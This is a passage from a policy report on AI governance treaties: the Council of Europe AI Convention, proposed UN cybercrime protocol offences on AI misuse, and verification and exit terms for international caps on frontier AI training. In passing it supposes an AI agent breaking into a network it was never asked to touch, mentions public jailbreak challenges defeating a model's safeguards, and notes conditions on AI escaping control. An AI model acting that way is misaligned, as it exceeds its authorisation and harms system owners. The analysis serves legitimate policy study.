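According to the explanatory report, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. They could speak in the full meetings, but governments kept them out of the group that wrote the text. Officials wanted to work quickly and speak candidly, and leaks had already complicated the talks. The European Commission at first preferred an open group, then gave way to the United States, Britain and some EU governments.

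Observers received drafts but had little time to comment, and confidentiality rules limited what they could show their own members. They still won some changes. Hoxtell credits campaigners with the requirement to assess AI's effects on human rights and with the wording that requires exempted security work to follow international human rights law. Closing the group probably saved time, but it also meant that the people who most wanted strict duties were absent when governments settled the wording.

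### What a party has to do

Most of the duties require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures on subjects such as transparency, equality and privacy. The word "maintain" matters, because a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough may not have to change anything. The more specific duties are these:

- It must have measures to identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including testing before first use "where appropriate" (article 16).
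- It must consider whether to ban or suspend any use that it judges incompatible with those principles, but the treaty itself bans nothing (also article 16).
- Where a system could significantly affect human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and to complain to an authority (article 14).
- It must try to ensure, as appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system (article 15).
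- It must give an independent body the job of overseeing compliance, and report to the other parties within two years of joining (articles 24 and 26).

These duties are much harder to check than those in the cybercrime treaties. An outsider can read a country's criminal code to see whether it punishes illegal access, but whether its transparency rules are "adequate" is largely a matter of opinion.

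The AI Convention also has no court of its own. States must settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose. The European Court of Human Rights might still use the AI Convention to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, the older treaty under which it hears complaints.

### The same system in a public office and a private business

Suppose a company sells software that predicts whether tenants will pay their rent. A city housing office uses it to rank applicants for public housing, and a private letting agency uses it to screen tenants. The software misidentifies a woman as someone with large debts, so both the office and the agency turn her down. Her country has joined the treaty but has not extended the treaty's main duties to companies.

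The treaty applies fully to the housing office. The state must have measures to assess the software's risks. It must also ensure that the person affected can complain and can learn enough to challenge the decision, and that an independent body supervises the office. These duties would still apply if the city paid the company to run the system.

She has a good case, but she might not win. The state must provide a remedy only for violations of human rights, and only as far as its other international obligations require one. The city could argue that a mistaken housing decision does not violate her human rights. Her case would be stronger if the software had misused her personal data or discriminated against her.

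For the letting agency, the state only has to address the risks by some appropriate means. It could publish a voluntary code for landlords and describe it in its report to the other parties. The woman would then have only the rights she already had under the country's privacy, consumer and discrimination laws, which might not include a right to an explanation. If her country had promised to apply the treaty's duties to companies, it would have to protect her from the agency too.

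The result changes again with other users of the same software.

| Who uses the software | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| City housing office | All the main duties apply |
| Company running it for the city | All the main duties apply |
| Private letting agency | The state must address the risks, but chooses how |
| Intelligence service, to protect national security | Nothing beyond existing international law |
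| Armed forces, for national defence | Nothing, as defence is outside the treaty |
| Company still testing it before release | Nothing, unless the tests could affect people's rights |

In practice, the city's duties may help some private tenants. If the city makes the company test its software and correct its errors, the company will probably sell the improved version to letting agencies as well, though that depends on how much business it does with governments.

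### One ratification after two years

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and nine states and the EU signed that day. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, the latest being Albania on 15 June 2026. The EU became the first to ratify on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The totals were still 21 signatures and one ratification in September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

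The treaty is therefore not in force, although some websites report that it is. BABL AI, for example, added a note in August 2025 saying that the treaty had enough ratifications and would take effect that November. The note listed Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified, but none of them had, and the first ratification came nine months later.

At least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from Council of Europe members. No EU country has signed in its own name. Unless one does, those three must come from 15 other members: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Switzerland was still discussing ratification in September 2026.

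The United States signed on the opening day, under President Biden, and remains a signatory. Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of the policies that had made the treaty easy for American officials to accept. The concession on companies secured an American signature, but without ratification that signature binds the United States to very little. Other states can still use the concession, but Britain, Canada and Japan, which also asked for it, have not ratified the treaty either.

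The Budapest Convention was slightly ahead of the AI Convention at the same age. Thirty states signed it on the opening day, and Albania, Croatia and Estonia had ratified it after two years. It received its fifth ratification after 28 months. To match that, the AI Convention would need four more ratifications by early January 2027.

These counts slightly understate the AI Convention's reach, because the EU's single ratification covers a market of 27 countries. But the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies by enforcing the AI Act, which it would do anyway. Norway has also promised to apply the treaty's duties to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. No other signatory has declared its choice, and each can wait until it ratifies.

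The Budapest Convention grew despite a slow start, but it gave governments a practical reason to join, because each new party could ask the others for evidence. A state that joins the AI Convention mainly gets a seat in the Conference of the Parties, where members will discuss how to apply the treaty. The Council also offers training and HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing AI systems, but states can use HUDERIA without signing. This weaker incentive to join is a better reason for pessimism than the AI Convention's slow first two years.

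### Can states tighten a framework later?

The AI Convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general principles and institutions and leaves the details to later agreements. Supporters can point to the ozone treaties, in which states agreed on binding limits about two and a half years after the framework convention. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief also by Hoxtell, suggests that the Conference of the Parties could eventually fill gaps through guidance or protocols. It also warns that, without active EU support, the treaty could become largely symbolic.

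States have four ways to strengthen this one:

1. **A new declaration.** A party can extend the treaty's duties to companies at any time. The drafters expected states that had not done so to change their approach as their own regulation developed. But a party can also amend its declaration in the other direction.
2. **Guidance from the Conference.** The parties can recommend how to interpret the treaty, as the Budapest parties do. The recommendations are not binding, and the Conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force. It must then adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, the method that failed for the UN Cybercrime Convention in Vienna.
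3. **An amendment.** Every party must accept it, so one government can block it, and each new member makes agreement harder. The drafters intended this route for minor changes.
4. **A protocol.** Willing states could accept stricter duties, such as compulsory testing by companies, without waiting for the rest.

A protocol is the most promising way to extend the treaty, but it could not cover military AI, because defence is outside the Council of Europe's remit. States that wanted limits on military AI would need another forum.

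The ozone treaties are an encouraging example partly because few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and the United States wanted limits. In the AI talks, the United States was the main opponent of binding duties on companies, and EU governments would not discuss security. A framework does not give governments a reason to want stricter rules, though it can save time once they do.

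The evidence so far supports the critics who fear an empty treaty. The only party to ratify it already had stricter rules, and no government has accepted a limit under it that it had previously resisted. The treaty may still be a modest success if countries writing their first AI laws use it as a model.

The drafters could have put pressure on states to go further. For example, a state's decision not to apply the duties to companies could have expired after five years unless the government renewed it, which would have forced each government to defend the exemption regularly and in public. American negotiators wanted to avoid defending it even once, so they might have refused to sign. But the United States was unlikely to ratify anyway, and the other states would have lost little by insisting.

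## Judging proposed commitments against AI misuse

The Council of Europe AI Convention is not a criminal law treaty, so governments that want international offences for AI misuse have taken the idea to the UN. In 2026 Russia and China proposed such offences for a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Several Western governments doubted that the convention needed a protocol yet.

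### Five questions to ask

The history of the cybercrime treaties suggests five questions for anyone assessing a proposal of this kind:

1. Do states mean the same narrow thing by the conduct, and do most of them already punish it? Hacking and child abuse images passed this test in the UN talks, and extremism failed it.
2. Does existing law leave a gap? If it does not, a new offence mostly gives parliaments more work. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime recommended in 2024 that states judge any protocol by what it would add, and warned that an early one could widen the convention prematurely.
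3. Can a state refuse an abusive request? The UN convention lets a state refuse if the conduct is legal at home. But two states that have both created an offence under a protocol can no longer use that ground against each other, so a badly drafted offence also weakens the safeguards.
4. Are the states that hold the evidence taking part? For AI this means above all the United States, and to a lesser extent China.
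5. Can it work with few members? Ratification is slow, so a commitment that helps its first few members has much better prospects than one that depends on nearly everyone.

The first two questions matter most when a commitment creates a new crime, and the fourth when it promises cooperation. Drafters can usually fix a loose definition or add a ground for refusal, but they cannot make up for it if the country where the evidence is has not joined the agreement.

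### What the existing treaties already cover

The offences in both cybercrime treaties are technology-neutral, so they cover a good deal of AI misuse. In the definition that the Council of Europe compares with the UN text, a "computer system" is any device or group of connected devices that runs a program to process data automatically, which includes servers running an AI model. "Computer data" includes programs, so the files that make up a model count as data, and someone who breaks into a developer's network to copy them commits the same offence as any other intruder.

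The Cybercrime Convention Committee deals with new technology mainly by issuing guidance on the convention's existing articles. In 2012 it confirmed that "computer system" covers smartphones and tablets. It later explained how the convention's offences apply to election interference (2019) and ransomware (2022). This method suits AI well because the committee can decide which offence a technique amounts to without defining the technique. Guidance needs no ratification, although it doesn't bind national courts.

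| Conduct involving AI | Budapest Convention | UN Cybercrime Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into or disrupting a network | Covered (articles 2 to 5) | Covered (articles 7 to 10) |
| Making a tool mainly for hacking, for criminal use | Covered, but reservations possible (article 6) | Covered, but reservations possible (article 11) |
| Faking an identity document to pass a bank's checks | Covered (article 7) | Covered (article 12) |
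| Obtaining money with a cloned voice | Less clearly covered (article 8) | Covered (article 13) |
| Fabricating sexual images of a real child | Optional (article 9) | Covered (article 14) |
| Making sexual images of a child who does not exist | Optional (article 9) | Optional (article 14) |
| Sharing intimate deepfakes of an adult | Not covered | Probably not covered (article 16) |

The Budapest drafters wrote their article on fraud mainly to cover people who manipulate computers, for example by altering bank records, so it applies less well to lies told to people. This seldom limits evidence sharing, because the parties can share electronic evidence of any crime.

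The two treaties differ more seriously on images of real children. The Budapest explanatory report puts altered photographs of real people in the same optional category as images made entirely by computer. A party that has opted out of that category need not punish someone who uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a child into a sexual image. Under the UN text, the child is an "existing person", so a party cannot use the option in article 14 to exclude the image.

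All these offences require a person to have acted intentionally. A criminal who tells an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to break into a bank's computers has committed illegal access, even if the software chose the method. If an agent given a harmless task breaks into a network that nobody told it to touch, there may be no crime. National law could punish a reckless operator, but neither treaty requires it.

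Technology-neutral wording can also expose people who test AI systems without permission to prosecution. SIIA, an American software trade association, argued in its *Industry Letter UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2024) that fear of prosecution would deter people from testing AI models thoroughly, including in different languages. The risk is greatest in countries where the crime of illegal access does not require dishonest intent.

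### What states proposed in 2026

The General Assembly asked the Ad Hoc Committee to draft a protocol addressing, among other things, "additional criminal offences as appropriate", in UNODC's wording. The committee invited written views before its January 2027 session, though the unresolved dispute over observers may take up much of that session.

Russia submitted a full draft of the protocol in June. Anjum and Abdalla report that it covers terrorism, extremism, public disorder, offences about historical content, trafficking, inducing suicide, misuse of personal data and the criminal use of AI. Grigory Lukyantsev, a foreign ministry official, described the AI item in November as the use of AI technologies for unlawful purposes, according to RAPSI. RAPSI reported in July that Russia's prosecutors also want the protocol to define "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence technologies".

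An offence in Lukyantsev's terms would depend on what each country's law already forbids, without defining any criminal conduct itself. In a country that punishes criticism of the army, someone who used a chatbot to write a critical post would also commit the AI offence. For conduct that is a crime nearly everywhere, such as fraud, the offence would add little except perhaps a heavier sentence. A legal definition of AI would also go out of date much faster than the definition of a computer system has.

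Russia's draft also has a catch-all clause, which would preserve the criminalisation of any other intentional unlawful act committed through information technology that causes substantial harm. The clause is unnecessary if it only means that states may keep their own laws, since nothing in the convention stops them. If it brings those acts under the protocol's rules on cooperation, those rules would cover an open-ended list of crimes.

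The draft is also broader than Russia's government once expected. After the main talks, the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh published a document predicting that the protocol would contain only additional offences. The 2026 proposals would also extend electronic surveillance and online undercover operations.

China's paper, dated August, proposes offences involving terrorism, extortion, prohibited goods, online gambling and intellectual property. It would criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. Companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using those services.

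The second standard matters more than the first. The UN convention already requires parties to be able to hold companies liable for taking part in its offences. A "should have known" standard could also cover companies that did not knowingly take part, and their safest response would be to watch their customers more closely. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that a draft Chinese cybercrime law would impose duties of this kind, requiring internet, telecommunications and banking companies to monitor users constantly and report things such as AI-generated "rumors" to the police.

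States that doubt the need for a protocol object for different reasons. The United States, according to Digital Watch, wants the committee to discuss a protocol's contents only after deciding whether it needs one. The EU and its members want evidence of a gap first, and would accept only clearly defined offences specific to cyberspace. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct, or where existing treaties already cover it. The United Kingdom would first ask whether the convention is insufficient, then whether other international agreements leave a real gap. New Zealand argues that a new technology or criminal threat does not by itself justify new treaty duties.

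A small protocol could meet these tests. The EU, Norway and the United Kingdom have in effect told sponsors what they would need to prove, which is more encouraging than the American position.

**Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador** broadly support the process but want limits. Brazil warned against creating offences that lack enough international agreement, and raised the problem of technology making violence against women and children easier. Ecuador suggested a structure covering new offences, digital evidence, cooperation with companies, proportionality and human rights. A successful protocol would probably be closer to these positions than to Russia's draft or the American refusal, because governments in the middle also decided much of the original convention.

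Propp describes the January session as "another opening for Russia's information control agenda". Russia does have an opening, but it cannot use it quickly. If the convention gains parties at the pace of the older UN crime treaties, it will not have the 60 it needs for a protocol until around the middle of 2030. The parties would then have to adopt the protocol by consensus or, as a last resort, by two-thirds of those present and voting. The 18 EU states that have signed, together with Australia, Britain and Canada, would have 21 votes, just enough to block a protocol if 60 parties voted. But they would have to ratify the convention first, and the United States would have no vote unless it joined.

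### Criminalising AI-made sexual abuse material

AI-generated child sexual abuse material is the best candidate for a new offence, as long as the offence covers realistic images and leaves drawings and fiction to national law. States in the UN talks agreed that the cybercrime treaty should cover child sexual abuse material, but in 2024 they were split over images of children who do not exist. Parties may leave such images out of the treaty's offence.

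That option made more sense when a realistic image was almost certainly a photograph. AI caused most of the gap it now leaves in the law. In a country that uses the option, a prosecutor may have to prove that the child exists, and a defendant with photographs of real abuse can claim that software made them. Police also lose time looking for victims who do not exist.

Free speech law is the main obstacle. The US Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography in 2002, and the United States accepted the Budapest provision on realistic images only as far as its constitution allows. In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law on computer images that a viewer could not distinguish from images of a real child. A protocol could use a similar test and allow a reservation for constitutional limits. Countries' laws would still differ, but far less than under the present option.

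Sponsors could also cover people who adapt an image generator to produce abuse images and then share the generator. The treaties' articles on criminal tools apply only to hacking offences. Prosecutors might charge the toolmaker as an accomplice, but they would probably need to link the tool to a particular crime. Article 11 tests both the tool's main purpose and its maker's intent, and sponsors could use it as a model for closing this gap.

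The case for a commitment on intimate deepfakes of adults is slightly weaker. The gap in article 16 is clear, but many national laws against these deepfakes are new. The United States made publishing them a federal crime in 2025 through the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a 2024 directive gives EU members until June 2027 to criminalise similar conduct. An offence limited to realistic sexual images of an identifiable person, shared without consent, would be narrow enough for states with different views on pornography to accept.

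Abusive requests are less likely for this offence than for political crimes, since a court can look at the image. A vague definition could still cover art or sex education, so the exemption for people with a legitimate reason to handle such material should stay. A commitment on this offence also works with few member countries, because each can prosecute its own residents without waiting for others.

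States can do most of this before 2030. They can change their own laws now, and Budapest parties that opted out of the provision on realistic images can withdraw their reservations. The case for a treaty offence would weaken if most states took these steps without one, or if sponsors insisted on including cartoons and text, which would revive the 2024 dispute.

### Sharing evidence on AI-run fraud

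Fraud is a crime almost everywhere, so governments need no new offence for fraud committed with AI. They should start with the treaties they already have. The gap is in speed and in access to companies' records.

For example, a gang might use an AI agent to phone pensioners in Brazil in the cloned voices of their grandchildren. If the agent runs on an American company's model, that company may hold the account holder's name, payment details and internet addresses, as well as the instructions to the agent. Those instructions could be the best evidence in the case, because investigators rarely get a fraudster's plan in writing. If a British company's software makes the voices, that company may hold the recording the gang used to copy a voice.

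All three countries belong to the Budapest Convention, so Brazil can ask the other two to preserve these records and then request them formally, with the usual delays. The Second Additional Protocol, once in force among the three, would mainly speed up getting the account holder's name. It would help less with the instructions and the recordings, because they are content.

The protocol's direct orders apply to a "service provider", which the Budapest Convention defines as an organisation that lets its users communicate through a computer system, or that stores or processes data for such a service or its users. An email company clearly qualifies, but the maker of a chatbot could argue that its customers communicate with software, not with other people. The definition probably covers a company that processes its users' messages, though a company that wanted to resist an order could dispute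 this for months. Guidance from the Cybercrime Convention Committee could settle the point among the parties without an amendment.

A useful commitment would therefore include modest promises: to treat AI companies as service providers, to keep current details for the large ones at the round-the-clock contact points, and to answer urgent fraud requests within a fixed number of days. States could still refuse requests on the existing grounds. Limiting the faster procedure to fraud would also make it harder for a government to use it against a journalist, although a request based on a false fraud charge could still succeed.

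This could work among a handful of countries if the United States were one of them. Without it, the others could share evidence about victims, phone calls and bank transfers, but often not the AI system's records. The United States has signed the Second Additional Protocol, so it seems more likely to ratify that protocol than the UN convention. Its ratification of the protocol would improve this proposal more than any change of wording.

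Criminals could make the commitment less useful by running openly available models on their own computers, where no AI company keeps a record. Police would then depend on banks and phone companies, as they do in most fraud cases now. The commitment would also do little against a gang whose host government protects it.

### Criminalising AI disinformation

States should reject this offence in the form China proposes. The objections to China's similar 2023 article still apply, and adding AI creates an odd result, because a person who used a chatbot to write a false rumour would be guilty but a person who typed the same rumour by hand would not.

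China can reasonably reply that AI lets one person produce convincing lies on a scale that used to need a large staff. Under Norway's test, a change of scale can justify a new offence, but that answers only the second of the five questions. States would still have to agree on what makes a statement false, who decides, and how much harm it must cause. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* separates offences against computers and data from offences about what people publish, and notes that national definitions of unlawful speech differ widely.

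A country that adopted the offence could also no longer refuse another adopter's request for a blogger's messages on the ground that her conduct is legal. It could refuse only if it suspected persecution or cited its own essential interests, and both grounds are harder to invoke against a friendly government.

Existing law covers some of the most harmful lies. Using a fake video of a finance director to make an employee transfer money is fraud. A fabricated court order can be forgery if its maker intends someone to act on it as genuine. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's guidance on elections likewise focuses on acts such as hacking election computers and altering voter data.

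A narrower offence of impersonation would have a better chance. It could punish someone who makes a realistic fake of a real person's voice or face, passes it off as genuine and intends to cause a specific serious harm. An automated call in an election official's cloned voice that gives the wrong voting date would qualify. A parody or an AI-written article that the government disputes would not. The court would have to decide whether the official really made the call, which is much easier than deciding whether a political claim is true.

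Even this offence is not ready for a treaty, because countries differ on how far criminal law should protect a person's likeness or an election. The case for a treaty would become much stronger if many countries passed similar laws over the next few years and found that suspects abroad were escaping prosecution.

### Making AI companies keep and hand over records of criminal use

This proposal would require companies to hand over existing records and to keep records they would otherwise delete. States can impose the first requirement, and mostly have the powers to do so. The second is much harder to justify, and only a narrow version looks acceptable.

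The orders for stored data in both treaties already cover the conversation logs of an AI company on a party's territory, whether or not the company counts as a service provider. The main gap is therefore the slow procedure for requests from abroad.

Neither treaty requires companies to keep data in case police want it later, so AI companies may have deleted their records by the time anyone asks for them, particularly if victims take months to report a crime.

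A company cannot keep only the records of criminal use unless it knows which use is criminal, so it must either store every user's conversations or have a way to search them for crimes. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that required phone and internet companies to keep data on everyone's communications, though not the content of messages. The court has since allowed general retention only within limits. The EU could therefore hardly accept a treaty requiring companies to store the content of everyone's conversations with an AI system.

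China's "should have known" standard would have the same effect indirectly. An AI company facing liability for crimes it failed to notice would keep more records and inspect more of them, even if the treaty had no retention requirement. The records handed over on request would then reveal much more about users, including what they had asked about their health or politics.

A better trigger is the company's own decision to close an account. If it does so because it has found evidence of fraud, hacking or child abuse images, it could be required to keep that account's records for, say, six months. Police would still need a legal order to see them. The company would not have to search anyone else's conversations, and limiting the rule to a short list of crimes would exclude political speech. Other companies could receive a preservation request in the usual way.

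Companies would have an incentive to look for less crime, because they would then have fewer records to keep. Regulators could reduce that incentive by requiring large providers to investigate credible reports from victims, though this would still miss crimes that nobody noticed. Small companies would also need a simple way to comply, or they might keep all their records to be safe.

This version could start with a few members, since each government would regulate the companies that operate on its territory. It would be useful on a large scale only if the United States and China took part, because companies from other countries hold fewer of the records. A survey of failed investigations would help governments decide whether to adopt the six-month rule. They would have good reason to do so if many serious cases collapsed because AI companies had deleted records of accounts they had already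 closed. If most failed because requests took too long, a retention duty would intrude on users without fixing the problem.

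## Judging proposed limits on dangerous AI capabilities

A government that joins a treaty against AI misuse agrees to police other people, while one that accepts a limit on dangerous capabilities agrees to hold back its own laboratories and armed forces, or a company that it relies on for defence software, tax revenue and a lead over its rivals.

Limits on dangerous AI capabilities lack much of what made the cybercrime treaties possible. Nearly every country punished fraud before anyone wrote a treaty about it, but states have no common body of law on how capable an AI system may be. A country also benefits from catching its own fraudsters even if its neighbours do nothing, but it may fall behind if it alone restrains its best AI developer. It will therefore want evidence that the others are restraining theirs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025),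 a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that states may refuse to limit themselves at all if they cannot check on one another.

### What companies and researchers propose

The mildest proposal is incident notification, in which a government that learns of a serious AI accident on its territory warns other governments. Another proposal is shared testing, in which states agree on how to examine a powerful model before its developer releases it. Baker and colleagues give the example of testing how much a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the tests showed too much risk, the developer would have to reduce it and test again before releasing the model widely.

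A training cap would go further. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips, and a cap would limit the number of calculations in any one training run. The most restrictive proposals would slow or halt AI development as a whole.

Some of the pressure for this comes from industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David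 Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

None of these measures is an obligation under international law. Amodei proposes an American law, which Congress could later repeal. According to Reuters, six American companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but that promise is voluntary. If one of them broke it, China would have no legal ground for complaint, because only a binding agreement between states would provide one.

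### Is arms control the better precedent?

One could fairly object that cybercrime treaties are the wrong comparison, because arms control treaties restrict governments, cover things governments want, and bind rivals who expect each other to cheat. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a July workshop paper, describes the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) as perhaps the closest existing agreement to a limit on AI.

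The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991 to reduce the missiles and bombers that carried their nuclear weapons. Each side declared what it had and where. Inspectors could visit bases at short notice and look under a missile's nose cone to count the warheads. They also watched the gates of missile plants around the clock. The treaty ran for 15 years and could be extended five years at a time. Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" put its supreme interests at risk.

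The objection is right that rivals have let each other inspect their most valued weapons, and the cybercrime treaties contain nothing as intrusive. But START had several advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Its inspectors counted large objects that satellites could also see, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can copy, and the chips that trained it also do ordinary commercial work. Both sides had far more warheads than they needed, so they mostly gave up a surplus, while developers under a training cap would give up something that nobody has yet and that might prove decisive. START also took about twelve years, from the start of formal talks in 1982 until the treaty took effect in December 1994.

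Treaties on weapons that states have not yet built are a closer match, and their record is mixed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, including future ones. It lasted thirty years, until the United States decided it wanted such defences and withdrew. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and their guns, but Finke notes that several members violated its spirit or its terms before Japan gave notice to end it.

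The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of a ban without verification. It has no inspections, partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. No state has ever withdrawn, but a state that can cheat without much risk has no need to. Russia's president Boris Yeltsin later admitted that his country had violated the convention.

Arms control is therefore a better guide than cybercrime treaties to what a limit on AI capabilities would have to contain. The cybercrime treaties are still useful for understanding what happens when many governments negotiate a text, postpone the hard parts and then have to ratify it.

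### Following one check on computing power

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks for inspectors: confirming that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and confirming that there is no large undeclared computing elsewhere. They describe six ways to do this, each of which could in principle work on its own.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
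| Security features in chips | Chips keep a log of what they have done | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measured use with declared use | Needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
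| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Other states cannot easily confirm the findings |

To illustrate how a check might work under the third method, suppose an agreement caps any training run at 100 units of computing. Over three months, a company's data centre uses 150 units. The company declares that it spent 90 on training a new model and 60 on answering customers' questions.

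1. The company records the model, data and code that it used. It could lodge a digital fingerprint of these files, which would expose any later change without revealing what is in them.
2. Power meters that both sides have examined measure the electricity the chips consume. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing took place.
3. The inspectors choose parts of the declared work at random. A small group of computers, guarded by both sides, repeats those parts to see whether the results match.
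4. The inspectors add up the declared work. If the meters point to 150 units, the total fits. If they point to 170, the company has 20 units to explain.
5. Inspectors then visit the site, count the chips and interview staff about anything that does not fit.

This could catch a careless cheat, but a careful one could evade it in several ways. The company might use 15 of the 60 "customer" units for more training, which would bring the run to 105 and break the cap. Repeating a sample of the work should reveal this, unless the company has designed code and data to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved research problem.

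The company could also claim that its training was inefficient, so that 90 units of useful work took as much electricity as 105 normally would. To check this, the inspectors would need to estimate how efficient the work could have been, which is another unsolved problem.

A bigger gap is that meters can only be installed in known data centres. Hidden sites would have to be found through intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and satellite images. The methods are also designed for projects that run thousands of advanced chips for several months, so they would not detect a small project.

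An agreement can also fail even when inspectors correctly confirm that everyone is complying. A developer that finds a better training method can build a more capable model without exceeding a limit on computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Baker and colleagues accept that confirming compliance with a technical rule is different from showing that the rule makes anyone safer.

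They are optimistic about the long run, since they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expect states to be able to evade the methods based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, so verification of a cap agreed soon would depend mostly on these and on spies. That would be weaker than the verification START offered.

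Inspection carries risks for honest states too. A device that monitors a rival's data centre might leak the rival's models, and a government could demand inspections mainly to learn secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest vetting the devices jointly and using them only at very large computing sites. They would also want several parties to approve the use of any device that could switch chips off.

### How an agreement would end

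Most proposals to limit AI assume that the limits will be relaxed one day, but few explain when. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mainly cover members that want to leave early. The arms treaties in the table are the most relevant.

| Treaty | Duration | Leaving early | How it ended |
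|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years at least | No early exit; two years' notice to end it | Japan gave notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, for extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | Six months' notice, for extraordinary events | Expired |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to five more | Three months' notice, for extraordinary events | Expired after Russia had suspended its participation |

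States can dispute a withdrawal even when a treaty has an exit clause. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. Omitting the clause would not prevent disputes either, because the Vienna Convention sometimes lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw.

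Finke assumes an agreement among NATO members and China that caps the computing power used to train AI, and asks what should trigger a higher cap. A fixed date is easy to check and has many precedents, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Developers who expected the cap to lapse would also spend its last year preparing to race.

A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately. But governments might not want to leave the decision to a panel, and its members would need a standard to apply. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had raised the cap after the first result would have made a mistake.

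If states instead waited for a period without serious AI incidents before lifting the cap, they would learn little about what would happen without it, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

Finke's solution is to adopt the cap first and set the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. They would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

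A member could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. This period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap. Builders have finished a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so members would need to be free to respond in about that time. The UN Cybercrime Convention's one-year notice period would probably be too long.

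The deadlock over observers in Vienna suggests a problem with postponing decisions in this way. Under Finke's plan, a state that wanted the cap to end might only have to refuse every proposed condition and extension, although Finke suggests that the consent of some members could be enough. Drafters could also reverse the default, so that the cap continued for two more years unless members voted to lift it. That would give the organisation's work a better chance of success but make some governments less willing to join.

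### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China host most of the leading AI developers, so their talks matter more for these proposals than any others. After their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue. The United States had made no similar announcement when the Washington think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

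Both governments confirmed the dialogue in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the visit produced no formal AI agreement. Each government announced the results in its own statement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The wording is almost the same, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the American term.

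Neither government explained which incidents would justify an alert. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that month to advance the dialogue, and hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

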